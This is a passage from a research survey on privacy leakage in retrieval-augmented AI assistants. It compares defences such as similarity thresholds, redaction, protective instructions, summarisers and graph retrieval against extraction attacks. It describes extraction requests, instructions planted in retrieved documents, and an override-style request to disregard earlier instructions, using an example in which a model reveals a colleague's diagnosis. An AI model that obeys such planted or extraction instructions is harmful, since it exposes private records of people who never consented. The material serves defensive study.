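| 0.8 | 68 | 127 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 112 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 73 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

A threshold of 0.6 stopped nearly all leakage to off-topic requests with little loss of quality, but it barely reduced leakage to targeted ones. A threshold of 0.4 cut targeted leakage by 40%, again with little loss of quality. Only the strictest threshold stopped targeted leakage completely, and it lowered the quality score to 0.27 (the score without retrieval was 0.10). The loss of quality may be greater in practice, because the test questions came from the same source as the stored conversations and so probably matched them better than a real user's short question would.

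A threshold affects the two kinds of request differently because it tests whether a message is close in subject to a stored document. Random text from the web is not, but a message that names a disease is as close to the medical records as a genuine patient's question. Similarly, if a colleague asked the office assistant about Maria Keller's sick leave, the question would match the minutes far better than one about parental leave. A threshold strict enough to block the colleague's question would also block most honest ones.

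Qi, Sahu and colleagues found the same pattern with six attacks. Of the four defences they compared, the threshold gave the strongest protection, mostly against attacks whose searches don't read like natural questions. Similarity scores clustered around 0.2 for two of those attacks and around 0.4 for two attacks that produce natural-sounding text, so a cut-off of 0.3 falls between the groups. Raising it to 0.5 or 0.7 stopped almost everything but greatly reduced recall, the share of relevant passages that the search still finds.

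In their averages over four collections, the retrieval score of one natural-sounding attack rose from 24.5% to 31.3% with the threshold on. The increase probably comes from how the score is calculated, not from any benefit to the attacker. The score divides the number of different target passages by the number of passages actually retrieved, so a filter that removes repeated or irrelevant results can raise it by shrinking the denominator. LeakDojo's measures avoid this because they divide by a fixed maximum.

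Thresholds also reduce leakage in systems that store knowledge as a network. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested GraphRAG, a Microsoft system that extracts people, things and their relationships from documents and searches descriptions of them. On medical conversations, stricter thresholds reduced both extraction and answer quality. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, the leak stopped, but most questions retrieved almost nothing, so the system was in effect a language model answering from what it had learned in training.

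An operator can't copy a similarity threshold straight from any of these papers. Zeng and colleagues used distance, and for vectors of length one, a distance of 0.6 is a cosine similarity of 0.82 (or 0.70 if the software reports squared distance, as some does). Embedding models also spread their scores differently, so a threshold that is strict with one model may exclude almost nothing with another. LeakDojo's settings list a minimum similarity of 0.75, and one attack still reached 88.3% cumulative leakage on the Enron emails. The only safe way to set a threshold is to run real questions and test attacks on the same index and see where the scores fall.

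### Defences that change scores and defences that change text

The defences discussed so far affect which passages are chosen. In *Mind the Hook* (August 2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang compared defences of this kind with some that alter the text itself. They read each defence's code to find which stage of the pipeline it changed, then measured leakage in the answers. The system was small, with Phi-3-mini as the language model, three collections of 50 documents each, and five passages per question.

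Three of the defences added random noise to the retrieval scores, an idea borrowed from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a result. They could affect an answer only by changing which passages the model received, because their code for altering the answer itself was a placeholder that returned the text unchanged. Without any defence, the answers revealed an average of 3.93 names and email addresses per run. With each of the three noise-based defences, the average was slightly higher, by no more than 7%.

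We would expect this from the example with ten passages if most documents in the collection contain names. Noise may replace one passage with another, but the replacement also contains names. Changing the selection can protect Keller only if the passage that replaces the minutes is harmless.

The same three defences would look useful if judged by a membership-inference test, in which the attacker tries to work out which documents are in the collection. They cut the attacker's score from 70.5 to between 41.5 and 59.3, where guessing would score 50. Li and colleagues wrote the defences themselves, so the result isn't evidence against the published methods that inspired them. But it shows that a defence can appear to protect text on a benchmark without ever touching that text.

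Another defence replaced names and addresses with invented ones, both in the retrieved passages and in the answer. To test it, the researchers planted a unique email address (a canary) in each of 50 documents and ran the attack three times. Across the three runs, the attacker recovered 53 of 150 canaries without the defence and none with it. The planted addresses used a domain that was not on the defence's list of replacements, and the test looked for exact matches, so the scoring could not have produced the zero by accident.

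The emails were synthetic and the model was small, but even a stronger model could not copy an address that the defence had already removed from its input. The risk is that the defence fails to recognise a private detail. Email addresses are easy to find because they have a regular form. Names are harder, and the evidence on them is much weaker. Recorded name leaks fell from 1.75 per run to zero, but partly because the scoring tool did not count any name on the defence's replacement list. A simpler defence that masks anything shaped like an email address cut leaked addresses on the synthetic emails from 5.30 per run to zero, while the count of leaked names rose from 4.00 to 6.15.

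## Instructions and the order of text in the prompt

When software that replaces private details misses one, that detail reaches the model, which may repeat it in the answer. Most operators try to prevent this by writing instructions, with mixed results.

### One sequence of text

A language model receives the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the user's message as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens in that sequence mark where the operator's text ends and the user's begins, and the model learns during training how much weight to give the text after each marker. An ordinary model has no separate component that checks who wrote a sentence before the model acts on it.

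Retrieved passages make the boundary even less clear, because many systems place them in front of the user's question. Suppose the personnel minutes in the parental-leave example end with "Please read these minutes in full to anyone who missed the meeting." The secretary meant this for the personnel team. If a member of staff tells the assistant that they missed the meeting, the model could treat the sentence as an instruction and copy out the minutes, including Maria Keller's diagnosis. The system prompt forbids discussing colleagues, but the sentence in the minutes and the user's message both seem to call for it. The model has to resolve this conflict using the wording and position of the text.

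A base model only continues text. It learns to follow commands through instruction tuning, in which developers train it further on requests paired with good responses. Qi, Zhang and colleagues sent the same kind of extraction request to the base and tuned versions of four open-weight models. Tuning raised the similarity between the answers and the retrieved text by an average of almost 66 points on a 100-point scale. An operator can't avoid this by choosing an untuned model, because it would be a poor assistant.

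The operator can easily change the text of the system prompt. If the operator built the system, its software also sets the order of the prompt's parts. Whether the model treats those parts differently depends on its training and internal computation, which customers of a hosted model can't change.

### Where the request stands

Qi, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of text order on Mistral-Instruct-7b, using the same Wikipedia articles and questions as in their work on passage length. They moved the extraction request but not the passages.

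In the first test, the request came either before all the passages or after them. The model copied more when the request came first, and the difference was larger with longer passages. The researchers conclude that the model can more easily repeat text that comes right after an instruction than go back to repeat its input from the beginning.

In the second test, the prompt held 16 passages of up to 128 tokens, and the researchers tried the request in each of the 15 gaps between them. The request now asked for the text on both sides. The model copied most when the request was near the beginning or end of the context, and least when it was past the middle but not near the end.

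The researchers suggest that this pattern arises because the model's method of encoding position favours recent text, while the restriction that each token can draw only on earlier tokens favours text at the beginning, which all later tokens can use. Neither tendency does much to favour text in the middle.

The scoring may also have contributed, because it may favour long unbroken runs of copied text. Placing the request after the first passage leaves 15 passages in a row, while placing it in the middle leaves only eight on each side. But this effect alone would put the lowest point exactly in the centre, so it can't fully explain the result.

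Qi, Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because most current systems put the user's message last, not among the passages. The first test suggests that putting it last reduces copying, at least with a small model from 2023, so moving the question ahead of the passages might make copying easier. The effect is probably smaller in stronger models, because the largest model in the paper already copied almost everything with the request at the end.

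The middle positions are more relevant to planted documents, because those appear among the passages. The ranking determines where a planted document appears in the prompt, so a reranker could change how strongly the model responds to it. The experiment is only indirect evidence of this, because it moved a user's request rather than a planted document.

It also doesn't show whether a private passage is safer in one position than in another, because the passages stayed in place. In the closest test, by Zeng and colleagues, a reranker could only swap two passages, and leakage hardly changed. Operators therefore have little reason to think that moving sensitive passages to the middle of the prompt would protect them.

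### What protective instructions achieve

Qi, Zhang and colleagues also tested a one-sentence system prompt that told Llama 3 8B, another small open-weight model, not to repeat anything from the context. The reconstruction rate, their measure of how much text the attacker recovered, fell from 88.88% to 87.57%. Similarity in wording fell from 91.29 to 91.13, while similarity in meaning rose from 97.08 to 97.13. They report no margins of error, but changes this small are of no practical use.

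The 88.88% reconstruction rate is probably a share of the text that the searches retrieved. The paper defines the rate as a share of the original text in the knowledge base, but the answers were too short to reproduce that much of the whole collection. It has about 1.57 million words, and if the researchers kept their earlier settings, 230 answers of at most 512 tokens would total fewer than 90,000 words, or under 6% of the collection.

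Other tests found larger effects. Qi, Sahu and colleagues used a system prompt that told the model not to reveal raw or private information from the retrieved documents. On average across four collections, this prompt reduced both copying and the success rate for most of their six attacks. The exception was an attack that asks ordinary-looking questions and never asks for a copy. A rule against copying does little against this attack because each answer looks like a normal response.

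The size of the effect also depends on the attack and the system. In the 2025 laboratory tests of commercial models, a simple instruction stopped nearly all extraction by older attacks, but a similar one only partly protected the agent that Zang and colleagues attacked. A protective instruction that works well against older attacks may therefore fail against newer ones.

### An instruction to use other words

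The October 2026 testbed of Liu and colleagues provides the most careful measurement of what an instruction does to facts. One of its protections told the model to answer concisely in its own words and to disregard irrelevant text. (A separate summarising component, which shortens the passages before the model sees them, is a different design.)

A model may already know some of the facts in a document, so the researchers ran each attack with the document in the prompt and again without it. The difference is what the document contributed. They then compared that difference with and without the instruction:

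effect of the instruction = (F₁ − F₀ with the instruction) − (F₁ − F₀ without it)

F₁ is the percentage of hidden facts that the attacker recovered when the document was in the prompt, and F₀ is the percentage when it was not. A negative result means the instruction protected facts.

With 80 documents and three requests per document, the instruction's effect was −0.4 percentage points on Qwen3-8B (95% interval −8.3 to 7.5) and 0.0 on Phi-4-14B (−7.9 to 8.3). The best estimate is that the instruction made no difference for these facts. A benefit of a few points is possible, but one of 20 points would be very hard to reconcile with the data. Liu and colleagues had planned the Qwen3-8B comparison as their main test, so it is less likely that they picked a striking result afterwards.

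In exploratory comparisons on two smaller models, using the same 80 documents, the attacker's recovery of facts was 3.8 points lower with the instruction than without it on Qwen2.5-3B, and 10.4 points higher on Mistral-7B. The 90% interval for Mistral-7B was 2.9 to 17.9 points, so the increase seems real, but it was one of many comparisons and could be due to chance. It is still a good reason to test an instruction on the model that will use it.

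Liu and colleagues then allowed seven requests and added a stricter system prompt that forbade the model to expose raw database content or any fact available only from the database. The table gives the change in percentage points caused by each instruction, with 95% intervals in brackets, after subtracting what the model could produce without the document.

| Model | Instruction | Change in copying of 20 tokens in a row | Change in exact facts recovered |
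|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Use your own words | −36.2 (−48.8 to −23.8) | −0.8 (−7.9 to 6.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | Do not expose content | −12.5 (−21.2 to −5.0) | +2.5 (−3.8 to 8.3) |
| Phi-4-14B | Use your own words | −28.7 (−40.0 to −17.5) | +0.4 (−7.1 to 7.9) |
| Phi-4-14B | Do not expose content | −3.8 (−12.5 to 5.0) | −0.8 (−6.7 to 5.0) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Use your own words | −42.5 (−55.0 to −30.0) | 0.0 (−8.8 to 8.3) |
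| Qwen2.5-3B | Do not expose content | +11.2 (1.2 to 21.2) | +1.7 (−5.4 to 8.8) |
| Mistral-7B | Use your own words | −32.5 (−45.0 to −20.0) | +6.7 (−2.5 to 16.2) |
| Mistral-7B | Do not expose content | +3.8 (−6.2 to 13.8) | −5.4 (−12.9 to 2.1) |

Asking for different wording reduced copying by 29 to 43 points on every model. The outright ban, which told models what to keep secret, clearly reduced copying on only one model and increased it on another. Neither instruction had a clear effect on the leakage of exact facts. A model can follow the first instruction and still reveal Keller's diagnosis in different words.

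The instruction had almost no effect on the recovery of short, exact facts, but there are signs that it protects other content. When the correct answer was at least four tokens long, the instruction cut recovery by 16.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 13.2 on Phi-4-14B over the same seven requests. Some of that drop may be due to the model rewording the fact, which the exact-match test would miss.

Human raters, who would be harder to mislead, also saw less recovery. They judged that 50.0% of answers generated without any protection revealed a substantial part of the source, compared with 30.6% of those generated with an instruction of this kind. Each figure is based on 36 answers, and the intervals overlap. The share fell from 33.3% to 5.6% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 66.7% to 55.6% on Phi-4-14B.

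The instruction to use other words made answers somewhat worse for ordinary users. Scores for word overlap with the correct answer fell by 4 to 8 points on all four models, though this measure penalises long answers and so may exaggerate the harm. Scores on a second measure, less sensitive to answer length, fell by 3.4 points on Qwen3-8B, which could be noise, but by 23.1 on Qwen2.5-3B. The ban on exposing content did much less harm, changing scores by no more than about 3 points on either measure.

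### Position-insensitive encoding

Qi, Zhang and colleagues suspected that Llama 3 did not follow their protective instruction because models give too much weight to the last instruction in the input, which was the attacker's. They therefore used Position-Insensitive Encoding (PINE) to change how the model processes order.

Normally, a model numbers the tokens from first to last. As it processes each token, a mechanism called attention determines how much to draw on each earlier token. Text at the end can draw on everything before it, while text at the beginning can't draw on anything later. PINE changes this as follows:

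1. The software divides the input into segments. The retrieved passages and the user's message form a group, and the system prompt stays outside it.
2. Words keep their normal order within each segment, so the sentences still make sense.
3. Attention between segments in the group runs in both directions. The first passage can draw on the user's message, and the user's message can draw on the first passage.
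4. The model uses the attention scores to sort the segments by how strongly they relate to the text it is processing. The sorted order replaces the order in which the software supplied them.

If the method works as intended, moving a segment within the group doesn't change the answer, so the user's message no longer has the advantage of coming last. The system prompt keeps its separate position.

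The researchers tested the encoding and the one-sentence instruction on Llama 3 8B, separately and together.

| Protection | Similarity in wording (ROUGE-L) | Similarity in meaning (BERTScore) | Reconstruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.29 | 97.08 | 88.88% |
| Instruction not to repeat | 91.13 | 97.13 | 87.57% |
| Position-insensitive encoding | 71.29 | 92.14 | 58.03% |
| Both | 67.25 | 91.26 | 52.34% |

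The encoding alone cut the reconstruction rate by about 31 points, while the instruction alone cut it by about 1. Adding the instruction to the encoding cut the rate by nearly 6 more points. The instruction may work better when the attacker's message no longer comes last in the prompt, but one set of results without margins of error isn't enough to establish that. Even with both protections, the attacker recovered more than half the text.

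The reduction in copying could be smaller for other extraction requests. The request in this test identified the text to copy by its position in the prompt, and an encoding that hides the order of the segments may have made that request hard to follow. The comparison also measures only copying. If the encoding made the model worse at using its documents, both copying and the quality of ordinary answers would fall.

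Another limitation is that the grouping separates only the system prompt from the rest of the text, so the user's message and the retrieved passages have equal standing. If one of those passages is a planted document, the encoding does not mark its instructions as less trustworthy than the user's question.

An operator who runs an open-weight model such as Llama 3 can modify the model's software to use this encoding. With a closed model, only the vendor could add it, because the third and fourth steps change how the model computes attention, and that computation runs on the vendor's servers. A customer could shuffle the passages before sending them, but this isn't equivalent, since the model would still process the shuffled text in order.

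A vendor can also pursue the same goal by training the model to give the system prompt priority over the user's message and to treat retrieved text as information only. This needs no change to the attention calculation. Results from Qi, Sahu and colleagues suggest that safety training already affects how models respond to competing instructions. They compared four wordings of the extraction request, and the one that openly told the model to disregard its earlier instructions succeeded least often. They explain that such language often triggers a model's built-in safety mechanisms. That helps against crude requests, but less against the other three wordings.

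### Models that follow instructions well

If extraction works by giving the model an instruction, models that follow instructions better should leak more. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in their LeakDojo tests, where models' leak-trigger rates correlated with their scores on the IFEval benchmark (r = 0.578, p = 0.039). IFEval measures how well models follow instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a required keyword.

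This moderate relationship leaves about two-thirds of the variation between models unexplained. The p-value implies that the calculation used 13 models. With so few, the 95% interval for r runs from about 0.04 to 0.86, so the true relationship could be very weak or very strong.

The paper's main results also show how much leak-trigger rates depend on the attack. The table gives the rate for each of the six main models, averaged over the four collections. Attacks A and B are the same as in the earlier table of LeakDojo results.

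| Model | IFEval score | All six attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 92.5 | 78.4% | 99.5% | 44.4% |
| o4-mini | 91.5 | 65.7% | 93.5% | 48.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 86.5 | 74.7% | 91.3% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.3 | 71.6% | 92.5% | 11.9% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 85.2 | 62.6% | 60.6% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.2 | 53.6% | 33.6% | 99.2% |

Models with higher IFEval scores generally leaked more often under attack A. Under attack B, the three models that leaked almost every time include the two with the lowest scores. On the Enron emails, cumulative leakage under attack B was 64.4% for DeepSeek-V3 but only 3.3% for GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 scored ten points higher. Under attack A, it was 6.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 83.2% for GPT-5.1.

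DeepSeek-V3 also has a large influence on the overall pattern. The correlation between the IFEval score and the average over all attacks is about 0.78 for the six models in the table, but falls to about 0.38 without DeepSeek-V3.

The likely explanation is that copying depends on both the model's ability to carry out the request and whether its safety training leads it to refuse. IFEval measures something close to that ability. Whether a model refuses depends on the wording of the request and on its safety training, which differs between developers. GPT-5.1 was able to copy retrieved emails in attack A but rarely complied with attack B.

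A comparison by Qi, Sahu and colleagues fits this account. When the request explicitly asked for a copy, two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, copied more text than two small open-weight models did. When the attack used ordinary-looking questions, the two groups leaked similar amounts. The researchers attribute the closed models' greater copying to better instruction-following, although those models probably differ from the small ones in many other ways.

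A low IFEval score is therefore a poor reason to choose a model for private documents. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest score of the six models and still copied text in response to nearly every request from attack B. A model that is bad at following instructions may also ignore the operator's instructions. Better instruction-following could improve privacy if the model reliably put the operator's instructions above the user's, but IFEval can't measure that because its instructions come from only one source.

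An operator can also have software check the user's message before it reaches the answering model. In LeakDojo, one such filter cut cumulative leakage from most of the published attacks to below 1%, but it did not protect against reworded requests.

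## Replacing retrieved passages with summaries or facts

A filter on the user's message has to recognise a hostile request in every wording. An operator can avoid that contest by changing what the model receives, because a model can't reveal retrieved text that never reached it. The system adds one step between the search and the answer:

answer = M(system prompt, T(R(q, D), q), q)

T is the new step. It takes the passages that the search returned and passes on something shorter or cleaner. If T's output is the same whether or not the personnel minutes contain Maria Keller's diagnosis, no wording of q can make M reveal the diagnosis from those minutes. (M could still repeat it from earlier in the conversation.)

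The formula also shows a weakness in most designs, which is that T reads the user's message too, so the user has some influence over what T keeps. T is usually a language model that reads the private text in full. Such a T does not help an organisation that forbids any model to process a document, as with the labelled emails in Copilot.

### Four designs and one medical note

T has four common designs. It can copy the spans relevant to the question, summarize the passage, pass on a few separate facts, or keep the passage but remove names and other identifiers. The table shows each design applied to the minutes, for the original question about parental leave and for a colleague's question about Keller.

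| Design | "How much notice must I give for parental leave?" | "Why is Maria Keller away?" |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting spans | The sentence on the notice period | The sentence about her operation, word for word |
| Summarising | A line or two on the new notice period | Her illness and return date, in new words |
| Passing a few facts | "Parental leave requires eight weeks' notice." | "Maria Keller had surgery for thyroid cancer." |
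| Redacting identifiers | The whole minutes, including "[PERSON] will be off work until [DATE] after an operation for thyroid cancer" | The same text, if the search still finds it |

The first three designs drop the note when it is irrelevant to the question, so they work well against accidental leaks. They keep it when someone asks for it, because then it is relevant. A summary written before anyone has asked a question is less predictable. It might well mention that a colleague is on sick leave until May, since that came up in the meeting.

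Redaction treats both questions alike. It removes the name but leaves the diagnosis, which is not an identifier, so anyone in the office who knows which colleague is away can work out who it refers to. Some tools replace the real name with an invented one, which reads better, but if the invented name happens to belong to another employee, the assistant will give out false information about that person's health.

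### Why tests of summaries disagree

Zhang and colleagues found in *LeakDojo* that a summariser cut leakage by more than half. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, describe the reduction in their tests as marginal. Zeng and colleagues (2024) found mixed results, and Liu, Zhang and Wang found that summaries sometimes increased leakage in GraphRAG.

| Test | What the summariser had to keep | What counted as a leak | Leakage without and with summaries |
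|---|---|---|---|
| LeakDojo, average of 18 set-ups | Exact spans relevant to the question | Different passages, each more than half recovered | 11.8% and 5.0% |
| Zeng and colleagues, any medical text | Relevant parts, unedited | Near-copies of stored conversations | 113 and 52 |
| Zeng and colleagues, contact details in Enron emails | Relevant parts, unedited | Phone numbers, addresses and the like | 12 and 11 |
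| Lyu and colleagues, medical text, four attacks | Instructions not given | Requests that revealed any personal detail | 69–93% and 45–72% |
| Liu, Zhang and Wang, targeted medical requests | Relevant text, either copied or rewritten | Targeted details, entities and relationships | No fall in targeted details; some increases in the rest |

LeakDojo's summariser worked by extracting spans. It prompted GPT-4.1-mini to copy relevant text exactly, keep every number and date unchanged, and omit the rest. LeakDojo counts a leak only when the output reproduces more than half of a passage, so a summary that keeps 40% of a passage scores zero even if the model copies the whole summary. The scoring rule therefore accounts for some of the measured drop in leakage.

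The summariser halved the leak-trigger rate, to 17.9%, and left retrieval coverage almost unchanged. Average cumulative leakage fell from 6.4% to 0.6% on SciFact but only from 11.4% to 7.7% on NFCorpus, where two of the six models (Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3) leaked more with the summariser than without it.

Zeng and colleagues compared two summarisers on the smaller Llama 2 model. They instructed one not to edit the parts it extracted. They gave the other the same instructions without that ban, which allowed it to paraphrase but didn't ask it to. Allowing editing reduced near-copies of the medical conversations a little further, to 44. Near-copies of the Enron emails fell from 182 to 127 without editing and to 98 with editing allowed.

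These requests contained random text from the web. Hardly anything in a patient's record is relevant to a random web page, so a summariser that follows its instructions should return little or nothing. But when a request asks for phone numbers, the summariser has to keep them. For personal details from Enron, the detailed results show 12 leaked items without a summary, 11 with one and 12 with editing allowed. These counts do not support Zeng and colleagues' statement that summaries increased the leakage, and the run was too small to detect much. In requests that named a disease, summaries cut the targeted items from 89 to 42. However, a conversation counted only if the model also copied at least 20 tokens of it, so a paraphrase of the patient's story would not have been counted.

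Lyu and colleagues used the same source of medical conversations, with three passages per request and 100 requests per attack. Their measure is much stricter on the defence, because a request succeeds if the answer reveals even one personal detail, such as a name or date of birth. By this measure, a summary that cuts nine-tenths of a record but keeps the patient's name prevents nothing. Even so, "marginal" understates the effect they found. On Llama 2, the only model for which they give results without a defence, success rates fell by 17 to 24 percentage points, and the number of personal details leaked fell by 15% to 25%.

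The paper compares summaries with its own defence, which uses search scores to block suspicious requests. This defence rests on the assumption that an honest question matches several records about equally well, while an attack on one person's data matches a single record far better than the rest. On Llama 2, it reduced the success rates of four attacks to 0%, 0%, 3% and 8%. The paper gives no figure for how often the defence blocks honest questions, which matters because a question that only one page of the handbook can answer also has a single strong match.

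Liu, Zhang and Wang found the same difference between broad and targeted requests. On medical data, both copying and rewriting reduced leakage to broad requests, and rewriting did better. Neither reduced the leakage of details that were specifically targeted, and the share of entities and relationships that leaked could rise. They suggest that the summariser, guided by the question, gathers the sensitive details together and makes them more prominent to the model. The measure may exaggerate this rise. It divides leaked items by retrieved items, so if the researchers counted retrieved items after summarising, a shorter context would raise the percentage even if no more data leaked.

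The studies disagree mostly because they count different things. Summaries do well when researchers count recovered passages, because they cut much of the text, but badly when researchers count personal details, because they keep what the question asks for. LeakDojo's result is the relevant one for a publisher who fears bulk copying, while the other three studies are relevant to Keller.

### What summaries do to the answers

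Faithfulness is the degree to which the retrieved text supports the statements in an answer. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge it on ordinary questions. Adding the summariser lowered the average score from 64 to 49 out of 100. The score fell most on SciFact, from 64 to 35, and leakage had also fallen most there. They attribute the lower scores to broken context, arguing that a model makes poorer use of fragments.

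Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between faithfulness and security, because pipelines with higher faithfulness also leaked more. Their data support a narrower claim. Adding the query rewriter had already lowered faithfulness from 71 to 64 while leakage barely changed, so an operator can evidently lose faithfulness without gaining privacy. The summariser sharply reduced both faithfulness and leakage, so it could produce much of the correlation on its own. They also scored the answers' relevance and informativeness, and neither score rose with leakage.

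The loss was larger still in the study by Zeng and colleagues. Summaries cut the answers' overlap with the doctors' real replies from 0.39 to 0.13, eliminating about nine-tenths of the improvement over a model with no documents, which scored 0.10. The score depends on matching a doctor's phrasing as well as the medical content, so the quality of the advice may have fallen less than the score.

### Replacing passages with keyword-grounded facts

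Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KFS-RAG*, try to cut the text much further without losing the answer. Their system finds the one word or phrase in the retrieved text that matters most for the answer, and passes on only the facts connected with it. It works as follows:

1. The search runs as usual, and the stored documents stay unchanged.
2. A small, old model, GPT-2, writes a draft answer from the passages and the question.
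3. The software estimates how much each word in the passages contributed to the draft. It takes the model's attention weights, which record how much each token draws on the others, and combines them across all layers. The three highest-scoring phrases become candidates.
4. It deletes each candidate in turn and measures how much harder the draft becomes for GPT-2 to predict. The candidate whose removal does the most damage becomes the keyword.
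5. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, reads the passages and writes down the facts tied to the keyword, within a length limit.
6. The answering model receives those facts and the user's message. In an optional extra step, a model first rewrites the facts in the usual style of the collection, for instance as a sympathetic doctor would put them.

Step 3 is needed because attention is cheap to calculate but a poor guide to cause. For each layer l, the software averages the attention matrix A_l over the model's attention heads, adds the identity matrix I (to represent what each token carries forward from itself) and rescales each row to sum to one. It then multiplies the layers together:

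Â_l = rescaled (A_l + I) / 2

R = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1

Here L is the number of layers, and R is this product, not the retrieval stage. The entry R(j, i) estimates how much token i influenced token j, and a word's score is its average influence on the tokens of the draft. Step 4 then tests the best candidates directly:

importance of w = |loss with w in the passages − loss with w removed|

The loss measures how unlikely the draft answer is under the model. Testing every word this way would take one model run per word, so the attention scores first cut the list to three.

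In the paper's worked example, someone asks who made the devices that adjust the mirrors of the James Webb Space Telescope. The system selects the company's name as the keyword and a single sentence as the fact, and the answer is correct. When an extraction request is added to the same question, the keyword becomes "space telescope", and the model receives only a general sentence about the telescope, which it repeats. Little leaks, but the added request changes what the system selects, and the question goes unanswered.

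The table gives results for questions that need one fact per answer and questions that need several facts combined. Quality is the ROUGE-L overlap with the correct answer, and leakage is the ROUGE-L overlap with the stored text under targeted attacks. Llama 3 8B generated the answers.

| What the answering model received | One-fact questions: quality | One-fact questions: leakage | Several-fact questions: quality | Several-fact questions: leakage |
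|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.052 | None possible | 0.067 | None possible |
| Original passages | 0.141 | 0.913 | 0.593 | 0.813 |
| An ordinary summary | 0.073 | 0.482 | 0.421 | 0.449 |
| Facts about a random keyword | 0.063 | 0.238 | 0.070 | 0.223 |
| Facts about the chosen keyword | 0.140 | 0.238 | 0.474 | 0.285 |
| Original passages with a strict system prompt | 0.093 | 0.234 | 0.465 | 0.125 |

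For questions that needed one fact, the chosen facts produced answers as good as those from the full passages, with about a quarter of the leakage. For questions that needed several facts, answer quality fell by a fifth. Ordinary summaries produced worse answers and more leakage than the chosen facts for both sets of questions.

In the row for random keywords, facts about a random word leaked about as little as facts about the right one, so most of the privacy comes from passing on very little text. The elaborate keyword search makes that text useful.

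Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that a strict system prompt lowers leakage mainly by ruining the answers. This is true for the one-fact questions, but for the others, the prompt gave almost the same answer quality as their method with less than half the leakage. The prompt is still weaker protection, because the model receives the full passages and a differently worded request might extract them.

They also varied the number of facts from one to three. Each extra fact helped on questions that needed several facts, but on questions that needed only one, extra facts did not reliably improve the answers and could make them worse. For both kinds of question, leakage rose with each added fact, though by less each time, presumably because the facts overlapped. The question about parental leave asks for both the weeks of leave and the notice period, so a system limited to one keyword might answer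 only one part. Raising the limit to two fixes this but also gives every attacker a second fact.

The method adds only a small delay. Writing the facts took about three seconds, but the answering model then had much less to read and write, so an average answer took 6.67 seconds instead of 6.03. The method also remained fairly effective when the researchers planted instructions in the documents. On one-fact questions, leakage under targeted attacks rose from 0.238 to 0.323, compared with 0.937 with the original passages.

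These leakage scores all compare texts. None measures fact recovery, where a method that passes on one well-chosen fact is weakest. The system selects keywords by how much the draft answer depends on them, without checking whether they are private. If a colleague asks about Keller's absence, the draft will contain her diagnosis. Removing "thyroid cancer" from the minutes will degrade that draft the most, so the system will pick it as the keyword.

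### Entities and relationships in graph retrieval

GraphRAG also replaces passages with shorter text, but it does most of this in advance, by having a language model write the descriptions that the system later searches. From the minutes, the model would create an entry for Maria Keller and another for thyroid cancer, linked by a relationship recording that she had an operation for it. Her diagnosis, a passing detail in the minutes, would become a separate record filed under her name.

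Liu, Zhang and Wang compared ordinary retrieval with GraphRAG and a similar system, LightRAG, on 5,000 Enron emails and 5,000 medical conversations. They requested the retrieved entities and relationships. The table shows the results of 250 targeted requests on the emails, with Qwen-Turbo as the answering model.

| | Ordinary retrieval | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved entities that leaked | 10.2% | 73.6% | 49.7% |
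| Retrieved relationships that leaked | 6.3% | 74.0% | 43.9% |
| Contact details and similar items that leaked | 48 | 727 | 180 |
| Exact excerpts, mostly from generated descriptions | 0 | 3,854 | 780 |
| Exact excerpts from the emails themselves | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Source passages retrieved | 2,500 | 3,009 | 1,004 |

Almost everything GraphRAG's answers copied came from descriptions written by the indexing model, so little of the original wording appeared. The researchers conclude that graph systems leak less raw text and more structured data. The email results support the claim about structured data well. Indexing tends to turn details such as a phone number and its owner's name into a structured entry. On the medical conversations, the graph systems also leaked more entities and relationships, but all three systems leaked about the same number of targeted items (201 to 213 with this model).

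The claim about raw text is much weaker. Ordinary retrieval copied no source text either, because the request was for a list, not a copy. GraphRAG sends source passages to the model alongside the graph, and here it retrieved more of them than ordinary search did, so a request for verbatim text might have produced plenty. LightRAG retrieved fewer source passages, so the model had less raw text to reveal.

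The comparison of entities somewhat favours ordinary retrieval, because that system has no ready-made list and the model has to work out the entities itself. But this is also a real difference between the products. The graph already records who is connected with whom, and someone who wants that information can collect it steadily. In the medical graph, targeted requests had exposed about 5% of all entities after 50 requests and over 27% after 250.

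### Keeping the user's words from the answering model

The designs so far still show the user's message to the model that writes the answer. Cherubin and Paverd (2025), in *Highlight & Summarize*, remove it:

answer = S(H(q, R(q, D)))

H, the highlighter, reads the question and marks the useful stretches of the retrieved documents. Ordinary software then checks that each stretch is an exact, unbroken piece of a stored document, that it meets a minimum word count and that no two stretches overlap. S, the summariser, receives only those stretches, guesses what question they answer and writes a reply. S never receives the user's message, including any instruction to change the assistant's behaviour.

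Cherubin and Paverd, who work at Microsoft, also give a mathematical reason why this limits the user's control. Take all the outputs that a user could obtain with probability β or more by choosing the right input. Each input can have at most 1/β such outputs, since their probabilities can't add up to more than one. Therefore

number of outputs the user can control ≤ number of possible inputs ÷ β

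Someone who writes freely has vastly more possible inputs than a highlighter that selects one continuous stretch from 600 tokens of meeting minutes. The highlighter has 600 × 601 / 2 = 180,300 possible inputs, or fewer if there is a minimum length.

This bound protects a company from a chatbot that insults customers or promises them discounts, which is the design's purpose. Cherubin and Paverd assume that the attacker already knows every document, and they say they don't aim to prevent information extraction. One of the 180,300 stretches is the sentence about Keller. If a colleague asks why she is away, the highlighter will mark that sentence, the check will confirm that it is genuine, and the summariser will rephrase it.

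The design helps privacy in two ways. It drops unrelated text, as any span extractor does, and it stops the user from ordering the last model to copy its input. The minimum length prevents users from assembling messages out of single words, but it also forces the highlighter to include neighbouring words, which may be private.

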